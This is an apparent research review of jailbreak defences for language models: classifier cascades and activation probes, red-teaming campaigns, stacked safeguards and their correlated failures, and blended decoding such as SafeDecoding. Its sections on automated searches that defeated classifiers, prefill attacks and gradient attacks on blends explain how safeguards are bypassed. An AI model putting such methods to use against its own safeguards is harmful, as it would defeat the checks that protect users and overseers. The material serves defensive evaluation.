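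The comparison covers all the scores, not just the misses, so it differs from the breach correlation that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured for their seven safeguards. It may also make the probe look better than it is, because the attacks came from earlier red-teaming by people who were trying to get past external classifiers and had no reason to look for inputs that fool a probe. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for testing, but this probably matters little, because equal weights did almost as well.

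The production system is still a cascade, however, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score low does not have to get past anything else.

### Probes for Gemini

Google has deployed probes too. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect prompts asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above an upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. Unlike Anthropic's system, this one does not average the probe's score with the language model's.

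The cascade combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and sent about 8% of prompts to the language model. Here too, the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, because averaging over thousands of harmless tokens can hide a brief harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues designed new probes that use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. Their techniques lowered error on a fixed test set, but they concede that the techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker responds to the defence.

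### What the paid attackers found

Anthropic's production version was tested by human attackers who could adapt. The table compares it with the earlier versions. Costs are relative to the two-classifier system, and the last column gives the share of real traffic each version refused.

| Version | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Hours to find | Relative cost | Refused |
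|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 27 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 100 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 33 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 30 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The attackers reported the hours themselves. For the first two versions, the hours are for jailbreaks that answered all eight questions, and for the other two they are for serious vulnerabilities in general, so the column does not show a trend. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the total effort against the production version at 1,736 hours.

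The clearest result is the reduction in computing. The production version needs an eighth as much as the two-stage cascade, and Anthropic estimates that using it to guard Claude Opus 4 would add about 1% to the model's computing. The security gain is less certain. The production version had the lowest rate of the four, with one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, but if it were no more secure than the original pair, it would still have had at most one of the two versions' combined 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The evidence for a real improvement is stronger if we pool the three newer versions, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between them and the original pair less than 5% of the time.

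The campaigns differed in other ways. Before testing the two-stage cascade, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with marking schemes, and shifted the rewards towards jailbreaks that answered more questions. The extra information should have helped the attackers, but smaller rewards for partial success may have led them to submit fewer partial jailbreaks. The classifier versions also protected different chat models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter much more than the model they protect.

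Anthropic says nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production version, meaning one that got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. The one serious vulnerability got it to answer at least six of the eight, or 75%, which would be enough to count as a universal jailbreak under the threshold Timm and colleagues used.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on which system the new one is compared with. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from the 0.38% published for the original system to 0.05%. But the two-classifier version that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both exchange classifiers without a probe refused less than the production version. All of these rates are low; 0.05% is about one message in 2,000.

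During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could act as jailbreaks. Any system where several programs have to pass text to each other correctly has this risk.

### Experts and automated attacks

A company may face stronger attackers than people who hunt for rewards. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The paid attackers' failure to find one was therefore poor evidence that none existed.

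Government testers have had similar success. According to Anthropic, teams from the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards.

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues published an automated black-box search that defeated Constitutional Classifiers for about $330, using about 660,000 queries. They probably did not attack the production version with the probe, because their target was the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. Anthropic began running the probe version on real traffic four days later, and only as a trial in which its decisions did not take effect. We therefore can't infer from this result how much the probe would have helped.

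A later evaluation by Anthropic's own researchers was less encouraging. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of automated search against the company's deployed classifiers, then tested the resulting attack on 25 harmful biology prompts for each of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the latest deployed classifier. The paper's description doesn't make clear whether the probe contributed to the classifier's score, so this may not be a test of the complete production system. Even so, it shows that the attack still worked on a current classifier months after Anthropic had learned of it.

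The classifier did much better against the other 27 jailbreaks in the study, most of which almost never got past it. A few got past it more often, but they made the chat model's answers worse. One got 84% of prompts through on two of the three models and reduced the model's accuracy on harmless science questions by 10% to 14%. Some elaborate ciphers got through between 52% and 92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third.

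Such losses also protected the open-source pipeline, and Cunningham and colleagues measured similar losses under attacks on their original system. One jailbreak lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%.

Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks degrade a model's answers less as models improve. Averaged over all the jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 8% when it could reason at length. The automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by 2%, and attacks that were better at evading the classifier did no more damage to the answers. The test questions were harmless, so Zhu and colleagues have to assume that the model retains as much ability on harmful requests. They advise companies not to count on jailbreaks making answers worse when they argue that a model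 is safe.

The probe may benefit from the same progress in models. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained Anthropic's type of probe on 20 open models and measured how often it ranked a harmless example above a harmful one or, in a test of truthfulness, a true statement above a false one. In one model family, the error rate on the truthfulness test fell from 18% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 5.6% for one with 72 billion. In other families, doubling the size of the model cut the error by 7% to 24%. But these tests used fixed examples, so they don't measure how well a probe on a large model resists someone trying to fool it.

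### Monitoring across queries

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary of the February search, notes that Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the search, even with help. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its reward programme. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed specific countermeasures.

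UK AISI doubts that better classifiers for single exchanges will be enough, so it recommends monitoring for the many flags that such a search produces. That many flags would probably get an ordinary account banned.

A rough calculation shows why this could work. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, 660,000 ordinary queries would produce about 330 refusals. If the classifier flagged half of the queries in an automated search of the same size, it would flag 330,000. If the company banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts, which would probably cost far more than the queries. The attacker could spread the search over even more accounts, so the company would also have to recognise accounts run by the same attacker.

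Offline monitoring can limit the number of attempts an attacker makes, which another filter for single exchanges cannot do. Anthropic's risk report lists it among the company's safeguards, along with access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response to new attacks.

### The classifiers in late 2026

Anthropic now uses safeguards to separate two versions of the same model. Anthropic (2026) released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and a second configuration, Claude Mythos 5. The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follows the same pattern, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that they differ only in Mythos's more permissive safeguards. Someone who defeats Fable's safeguards in these areas therefore gets abilities that Anthropic otherwise reserves for vetted users.

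At least one jailbreak of Fable 5 was serious enough to prompt US export controls. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result against a known attack, but it does not show how well the classifier would block a new one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in its cybersecurity assessment. The model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Because it is more capable, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless requests. They block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch but still intervene more often than those of Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

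False alarms are a bigger problem in cybersecurity than in weapons questions, where the refusal rate is 0.05%, because defenders often ask the same questions as attackers. Better classifiers can reduce this problem. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers intervened 5% of the time on one benchmark with Opus 5, down from 42%, while measures of resistance to attack hardly changed.

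## Seven safeguards on one model, measured alone and together

Anthropic's tests compare complete systems. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed instead measured how much each safeguard contributes and whether the safeguards miss the same things. They attacked seven safeguards one at a time and then all together, using chat models that anyone can download.

### The safeguards and the attacks

Two of the seven safeguards check only the wording of the prompt. The likelihood filter screens for improbable text, and the token-anomaly check uses a simple statistic to flag unusual tokens. Two more are linear probes on the chat model's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer. Another is a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which classifies both the prompt and the answer.

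The other two safeguards change how the chat model answers. A refusal-priming prompt adds instructions that make the model more likely to refuse. A perturbation check makes several slightly altered copies of the prompt, has the model answer each one, and returns a refusal if most of the answers are refusals. The idea is that small changes will break a finely tuned attack.

The main target was Vicuna-7B, which is easy to jailbreak. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses harmful requests much more readily. Both models date from 2023. The 100 harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that pairs each one with a similar but harmless request.

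The main attack was a genetic search that assembled prompts from fluent sentences. It had access to the chat model's probabilities and to whether the safeguard would block a candidate, and it typically tried 720 candidates per request. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times against each safeguard, making 300 attempts in all, and started each search from prompts that an earlier search had found against the unprotected model. They later added a different attack, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt, typically trying only 24 candidates.

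### Three ways to fail together

Suppose two filters protect the homework assistant, and a pupil wants the full solution to one exercise. The first filter lets the request through if it is written as a play but blocks it in Latin, and the second does the reverse. The pupil can therefore get past either filter alone. To get past both, the pupil needs a single wording that works on each, perhaps a play in Latin, and the chat model must still understand it well enough to write the solution.

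Alotaibi and Ahmed measured both kinds of overlap and how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds. We can't work out the others from any one of these. In the example, we could know that the pupil can beat each filter separately without knowing whether a play in Latin would work. A prompt could also get past each safeguard alone but fail against the stack if one safeguard rewrites the prompt before another checks it.

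The distinction matters because developers usually test safeguards one at a time, with a new attack on each. Such tests measure how often safeguards fail on the same request, but the joint-failure formula is based on how often they fail on the same prompt.

### What each safeguard achieved alone

The table gives the results for Vicuna. The last column shows how many of the 100 harmless requests a safeguard blocked or the chat model refused.

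| Safeguard | Genetic search succeeded | Rewriting attack succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation check | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

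The guard model cut the genetic search's success rate from 74% to 3%. The perturbation check helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. Some of those five helped against other attacks. The likelihood filter stops machine-generated suffixes, and the priming prompt cut the success rate of one such suffix from 32% to 13%. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form but none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search.

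The guard model's result also depended on the attack. The rewriting attack got past the guard 19% of the time, although it tried only one-thirtieth as many candidates as the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard detects the genetic search's prompts as jailbreak attempts, whereas the rewriting attack changes the request itself until it looks harmless.

They add that the guard is still useful because 81% of the rewriting attempts failed against it. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard provided little protection against this attack. The priming prompt, which had done nothing against the genetic search, cut the rewriting attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. An attacker who can choose between the two methods would use the genetic search against the priming prompt and the rewriting attack against the guard.

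Searching against a safeguard can produce a better attack on the unprotected model. On Llama 2, the genetic search succeeded 15% of the time without a safeguard and 50% of the time against the perturbation check. Most of this difference came from the prompts themselves. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent one run's prompts from the perturbation search to the unprotected model, 42% of them worked. To get past the check, a prompt has to keep working after small changes, which probably makes it more reliable in general.

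An automated grader decided which answers counted as successes. When it judged the same answer twice, it changed its verdict 4.7% of the time. On samples from the Vicuna runs, a second grader agreed with it on only 78% to 87% of answers. One of the researchers labelled several hundred answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and counted more of them as harmful. Using those labels would raise the success rates by up to six percentage points. Errors of this size can't explain the gap between 3% and 74%, but they make the smaller differences in the table hard to interpret.

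### The same requests, with and without safeguards

For the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, the breach correlation across requests ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This may not mean that the safeguards share weaknesses. *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the study, found correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 and argued that the safeguards fail together because they all protect the same chat model.

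The revised version adds a control that undermines this explanation. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search three times on the unprotected model and found an average correlation of 0.62 between pairs of runs. Each run succeeded on about 74% of requests, so two independent runs would both succeed on 55% of them, and the correlation raises that to 67%. No safeguard was present, so this agreement came entirely from the requests, the chat model, the attack and the grader.

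No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation than the control. The two probes had the highest, at 0.65, but the control's correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.66 depending on the pair of runs.

This result is less surprising because five of the six safeguards in these pairs had no measurable effect on the attack. Attacking two of them is almost the same as attacking the unprotected model twice, so the correlation should be close to the control. We therefore learn little from this experiment about whether two *effective* safeguards would share weaknesses. The guard model was effective, and its correlations with the others were only 0.01 to 0.11, but it failed too rarely for these figures to mean much.

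Much of the correlation arises because the chat model answers some harmful requests more readily than others. To estimate how much, Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a model in which the chance P of a successful attack depends on the safeguard and the request:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + u

Each safeguard has a number, a, and each request has a number, u, which is higher if the request is easier to get answered. If the safeguards had nothing in common except u, their average correlation would be 0.49. The observed average was 0.585, so differences in how easy the requests are account for 83% of it. A simpler method, which holds constant how often each request succeeded on the unprotected model, removed 71% of the correlation and left 0.17. On Llama 2, it removed only 34%.

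The correlation between safeguards is near 0.62, but it would be near zero if they were independent. The control and the model help explain why the safeguards fail together, but an attacker benefits from joint failures whatever their cause. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for one pair in one run is typically 0.34 wide, so there could be real differences between pairs.

### The same prompts

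To find out whether safeguards fail on the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the unprotected model. They tested all 800 on every safeguard and the unprotected model.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both systems returned the unprotected model's answers. Without results for the unprotected model, one could easily mistake this correlation for evidence that two very different safeguards have identical blind spots. The token-anomaly check blocked 7 of the 800 prompts, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786.

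A filter can also block many prompts but add almost no protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), yet attack success hardly changed because nearly all of those prompts would have failed without the probe.

### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the genetic search against complete stacks on Vicuna. The "predicted" column gives the share of requests on which the separate attacks had succeeded against every member of the stack.

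| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly and perturbation checks | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Within the precision of the test, the full stack was no more secure than the guard model alone. No pair of safeguards did better than the stronger of the two on its own. But the six weaker safeguards together reduced attack success to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone.

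Wherever the test was precise enough to show a difference, the attack succeeded more often than the separate tests had predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the safeguards. For the pairs, chance failures in the attack's search seem enough to explain the difference, because the prediction counts those failures as protection. With no safeguard, each run succeeds on 74% of requests, but two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. Alotaibi and Ahmed's advice to attack the complete stack holds under either explanation.

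The results on Llama 2 were similar. The search succeeded in none of 300 attempts against the full stack, compared with 1.3% against the guard alone and 15% without safeguards. Without the guard, the six-member stack let through 6.3% of attacks, which is higher than both the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests and the 5.3% that the priming prompt let through alone.

The seven-member stack also refused 83% of harmless requests on Vicuna. The separate tests implied 60%, but the stack refused another 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. The priming prompt and the perturbation check probably combined to cause many of these extra refusals, because the prompt makes the chat model more cautious and so more likely to refuse most of the altered copies. The guard model alone refused only 26% of harmless requests, and attacks succeeded against it about as often as against the full stack.

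The stack refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. The prompts in both test sets resemble harmful requests, so the stack would probably refuse a smaller share of everyday requests. Even so, a company could hardly use a system like this.

The stack might show more benefit against the rewriting attack. The priming prompt let through fewer of those attacks than the guard did, so the two together could resist a wider range of attacks than either alone. A comparison based on the genetic search can't show this, because the guard alone stops nearly all of that search's attacks.

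### More combinations and newer models

One stack on two small, old chat models is a narrow basis for general conclusions. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested many more combinations, drawing on 19 attacks and 15 defences, and found that well-chosen combinations usually beat single defences.

Two output filters, Llama Guard and WildGuard, reduced attack success by 67% and 71% when used alone. Together they reduced it by 84%, less than the roughly 90% expected if their misses were independent. Three input filters together reduced attack success by 94%. The most thorough combination used two input filters, a safety prompt and three output filters. It reduced attack success by 97%, but also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 9% on an automated measure.

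Luo and Han then tested that combination on two more recent small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It reduced attack success by 100% and 96%, respectively, and refused about 8% of 250 harmless prompts. A stack with several layers therefore doesn't have to refuse most harmless requests, though Alotaibi and Ahmed's did.

The security figures are less informative, because Luo and Han chose attacks by how well they worked on unprotected models. They acknowledge that this may leave out attacks aimed at particular defences. Their results suggest that combining filters works well against jailbreaks already in circulation. When Alotaibi and Ahmed let the attacker check every candidate attack against the safeguard, most of their safeguards achieved very little.

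### Combining rules with models

Safeguards might fail together less often if they worked in completely different ways. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) tested this on checks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. For example, a check has to stop an agent from deleting a company's database. Yang compared a list of 174 text patterns with four language models acting as judges, on 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

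The patterns missed 13.4% of these actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about 8 actions (1.4%) would have gotten past both, and 7 did. If the misses of two judges that each missed 10.5% were independent, about 6 actions would have gotten past both, but 29 did.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the share of actions that every check misses, and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges, P is 5.2% and g is 10.5%, so n is 1.3, meaning they gave as much protection as 1.3 independent judges. Across all pairs of judges, n was between 1.2 and 1.6. When the patterns were combined with one judge, n was between 1.8 and 2.1, close to the 2 expected if the checks were independent.

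This doesn't prove that the patterns and the judges fail independently. Yang ran a statistical test for independence, but the data were too imprecise to establish it. On another research team's set of dangerous commands, where every check missed most cases, the failures of the patterns and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

A low correlation also doesn't make a check effective. The patterns missed 53% of one group of actions, which mostly involved cloud services and software infrastructure. Adding patterns for cloud services cut the list's overall misses by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. None of these tests involved an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none of them.

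### Models from different developers

Choosing judges from different companies helped much less than combining patterns with a judge. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, and its misses had correlations of 0.27 to 0.50 with those of the OpenAI and Anthropic judges, but only about 0.06 with those of the patterns.

Other studies have found the same problem in tasks unrelated to safety. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

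n = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r at 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only 1/r, or about 2.6 votes. This measure differs from Yang's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs joined judges from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

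Some of these errors may come from ambiguous sentences that people also disagree about. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Correlations have been even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

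Models from the same developer tend to share more errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), so using models from different developers can help somewhat. But the study also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. A company that picks the best model from each of several developers may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

One likely cause is shared training data. Ghanem points out that different vendors usually use different training procedures but train on many of the same public texts. Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that distillation spreads vulnerabilities from one model to another, so models that differ in design may be open to the same attacks.

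*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) provides some direct evidence about guard models too. It tested a safety judge called Jev on 267 harmful answers, and Jev confidently passed 30 of them. WildGuard, a guard model from a different developer, apparently missed 16 of the same 30, though it confidently missed only 12% of all 267. The numbers are small and the answers came from a fixed test set, but the results suggest that a second guard model may miss about half of the harmful answers the first one passes.

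## Blending the output probabilities of several models

Blending averages several models' probabilities for the next word while the system is writing its answer, whereas guard models and judges examine text that a person or a model has already written. Anthropic's production classifiers also use averaging, but they average two estimates of how harmful an exchange is.

### From scores to words

A language model gets its next-token probabilities from a raw score z for each token:

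p(t) = e^(z_t) / Σᵥ e^(z_v)

Suppose a pupil asks the homework assistant for a full solution, and the only likely first words of the reply are "Sure", "Sorry" and "Here". Their scores are 2, 1 and 0, which convert to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The system either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. The first word matters because a reply that opens with "Sure" usually goes on to give the solution.

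A designer can mix two models by averaging either their probabilities or their raw scores. Suppose one model gives "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 10%, while a more cautious one gives them 1% and 99%. Averaging the probabilities gives "Sure" 45.5%. Averaging the raw scores is equivalent to multiplying each token's two probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, which gives "Sure" only 23%. This method works more like a veto, because a very low probability from either model greatly reduces the token's combined probability.

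### SafeDecoding

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that a successful jailbreak makes agreement the most probable opening, but refusal words like "Sorry" remain among the model's top candidates. A defence may therefore only need to move those words up the list.

They first made a more cautious copy of the chat model, the "expert", by training it further on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. Both models process the user's prompt. The system considers only tokens that both rank highly, and scores each one as

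P(t) = p(t) + α · (p′(t) − p(t))

where p is the original model's probability and p′ is the expert's. With α between 0 and 1, this is an ordinary weighted average. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which gives 3p′ − 2p and so exaggerates the difference between the two models.

Suppose that under a jailbreak, the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and "Sorry" 5%, while the expert gives them 50% and 40%. "Sure" then scores 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3 and "Sorry" scores 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. These scores aren't probabilities, but the system can still pick the highest. The blend therefore refuses, although either model alone would most likely have agreed. To make "Sure" win, an attacker has to give it a lead over "Sorry" in the expert that is more than two thirds of its lead in the original model. But if the attack produces the same probabilities in both models, p′ − p is zero and the blend gives the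 same result as the original model.

The blend chooses only the first two tokens, and the original model writes the rest alone. This kept the extra time per token to between 3% and 7%. On Vicuna-7B, the defence cut the success rates of six kinds of jailbreak from 40–100% to 0–9%, while the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed.

Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. This test misses replies that refuse and then comply, which made up 31 of the 250 responses. On Vicuna, however, GPT-4's harmfulness ratings also fell to near the minimum, so the keyword test doesn't fully explain the improvement there.

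A bigger gap is that the SafeDecoding paper tests no attack designed to beat its defense. It proposes choosing α and the number of blended tokens at random to hinder such attacks. The image ensembles in earlier sections suggest that this would help only a little, because an attacker can average over the random choices.

### Later tests

SafeDecoding did less well in other researchers' tests. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with nine known attacks and 50 harmful requests. On average, the attacks succeeded 34% of the time without a defence and 18% with SafeDecoding. Four of the attacks also appear in the original study:

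| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, SafeDecoding | Llama 3.1, no defence | Llama 3.1, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 100% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Genetic search | 88% | 0% | 76% | 28% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 88% | 4% | 22% | 16% |
| Imaginary scenario | 100% | 0% | 42% | 44% |

The two studies judged success differently, so the columns for different models aren't strictly comparable, but results with and without SafeDecoding can be compared within each study. The imaginary scenario always worked on Vicuna without SafeDecoding and never worked with it, while on Llama 3.1 SafeDecoding made no real difference. SafeDecoding left refusals of harmless requests about the same on Llama 3.1, at 6% compared with 8%, but raised them from 2% to 16% on a small Qwen model.

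Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, tested a weakness caused by blending only two tokens. In the attack, the user supplies the opening of a harmful answer and the model has to continue it, which anyone who runs an open model can do. With a 10-token opening, the attack succeeded on Vicuna 68% of the time without a defence and 65% with SafeDecoding. With 20 tokens, it succeeded 69% of the time in both cases. This is a general attack rather than one built for SafeDecoding, but someone who knew how SafeDecoding works would probably try it first.

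Wang and colleagues also built a blend that does better. Their expert has only 1.1 billion parameters, but they trained it to refuse even after a harmful opening. It drafts a few tokens at a time, and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. The system relies mostly on the large model as long as that model accepts many of the expert's drafts. When it accepts few, the system gives the expert more weight and also considers tokens that only one of the models ranks highly.

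This cut the success rate of the 10-token attack on Vicuna to 11%, and the system took 8% less time per token than Vicuna alone. On Llama 2 13B, it took 29% less time but lowered accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 32% to 27%. Again, the researchers used only existing attacks. An adaptive attacker may be able to exploit the switching rule, because a prompt that makes both models comply also makes them agree, which keeps the system in its less cautious mode.

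*TrajGuard* (2026) groups SafeDecoding with several later methods that reweight tokens using a safety model. None of the studies described here tested such a blend against a search designed to attack it, so the mathematics is the best guide to how well it would resist one.

### The gradient of a blend

Gradient attacks on language models usually search for a prompt that makes an agreeing reply more probable. To build adaptive attacks on a defence based on a model's activations, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) changed the quantity that this search minimises. An attacker facing a blend of models can do the same by replacing the single model's probability with the blended one.

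Suppose the blend is P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Attacks normally use the logarithm of the probability, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of those of its tokens. For one token, the gradient is

∇ log P = (w₁p₁/P) · ∇ log p₁ + (w₂p₂/P) · ∇ log p₂

The gradient of the blended log-probability is a weighted average of the two models' log-probability gradients, so an attacker with white-box access can compute it as easily as for an ensemble of image classifiers. Each model's weight is its share of the blended probability. If two equally weighted models give a token 60% and 10%, the first model's gradient gets six sevenths of the weight. The search therefore concentrates on the model that is already closer to complying, and pushing that model to nearly 100% brings the blend above 50% even if the other stays at 10%.

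SafeDecoding's blend also has a gradient, 3∇p′ − 2∇p. Following it leads to prompts that make the expert agree more and the original model agree less, whereas an ordinary jailbreak makes the original model agree more. This may be one reason ready-made attacks did badly on Vicuna, and it suggests that an attack designed for the blend could do better.

Some blends contain steps without a useful gradient. In SafeDecoding, the list of tokens that both models rank highly changes abruptly. *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) blends a model's raw scores with a second set, which the same model computes from its answer so far, without the user's prompt. The second set's weight depends on the number of plausible tokens at that point, which can only change in jumps. An attacker can hold the list or the weight fixed while computing the gradient, then update it before the next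 step. This is the kind of surrogate gradient that broke several image defences.

Gradient attacks on text are already difficult against a single undefended model, and blending mainly adds the computation needed to run a second one.

### Models that use different tokens

Blending probabilities token by token requires all the models to use the same tokens, but models from different developers usually split text differently. If one model treats "unlocked" as a single token and another splits it into "un", "lock" and "ed", they have no matching probabilities to average. SafeDecoding avoids this problem by making its expert from the original model, and Wang and colleagues' expert has to share the large model's vocabulary. Designers therefore tend to use closely related models, which are likely to share weaknesses.

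Attacks are also more complicated when the models split text into different tokens, because the same prompt becomes a different sequence for each model and the attacker can't add up the gradients position by position. *SoK* notes that attacks developed with gradients can transfer less well between such models. But an attacker can also search without gradients. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) used only the models' token scores to develop prompts against several open models with different vocabularies at once. These prompts transferred to black-box models.

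A system that compares whole answers can combine models that split text into tokens differently. Each model splits the finished answer into its own tokens and multiplies their probabilities to get one probability for the whole text. This product slightly understates the text's probability, because other token sequences can spell the same text.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use such whole-answer probabilities to combine k models when at least s of them are safe but nobody knows which. They are mainly concerned with harm that no inspection of an answer can reliably find, such as a secret message in an image or a security hole in a long program. Their method favours answers that several of the models could easily have written. It works as follows:

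1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and return y with that probability.
4. If the system rejects y, start again. After R failed rounds, return nothing.

Write f(y) for the average of all k probabilities and g(y) for the average of the s lowest. A round draws y with probability f(y) and then accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability g(y). Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all possible answers, which is the chance that a round returns anything at all. The chance that all R rounds fail is then

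(1 − Z)^R

The main theorem limits the system's risk, meaning the chance that it returns an unsafe answer. For any set U of unsafe answers,

risk of the system ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

The proof takes two steps. In any one round, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is the sum of g(y) over the answers in U, so over R rounds it is at most R times that sum. Since g(y) averages the s lowest probabilities, it can't exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest. Adding up the s safest models' average over all the answers in U gives their average risk.

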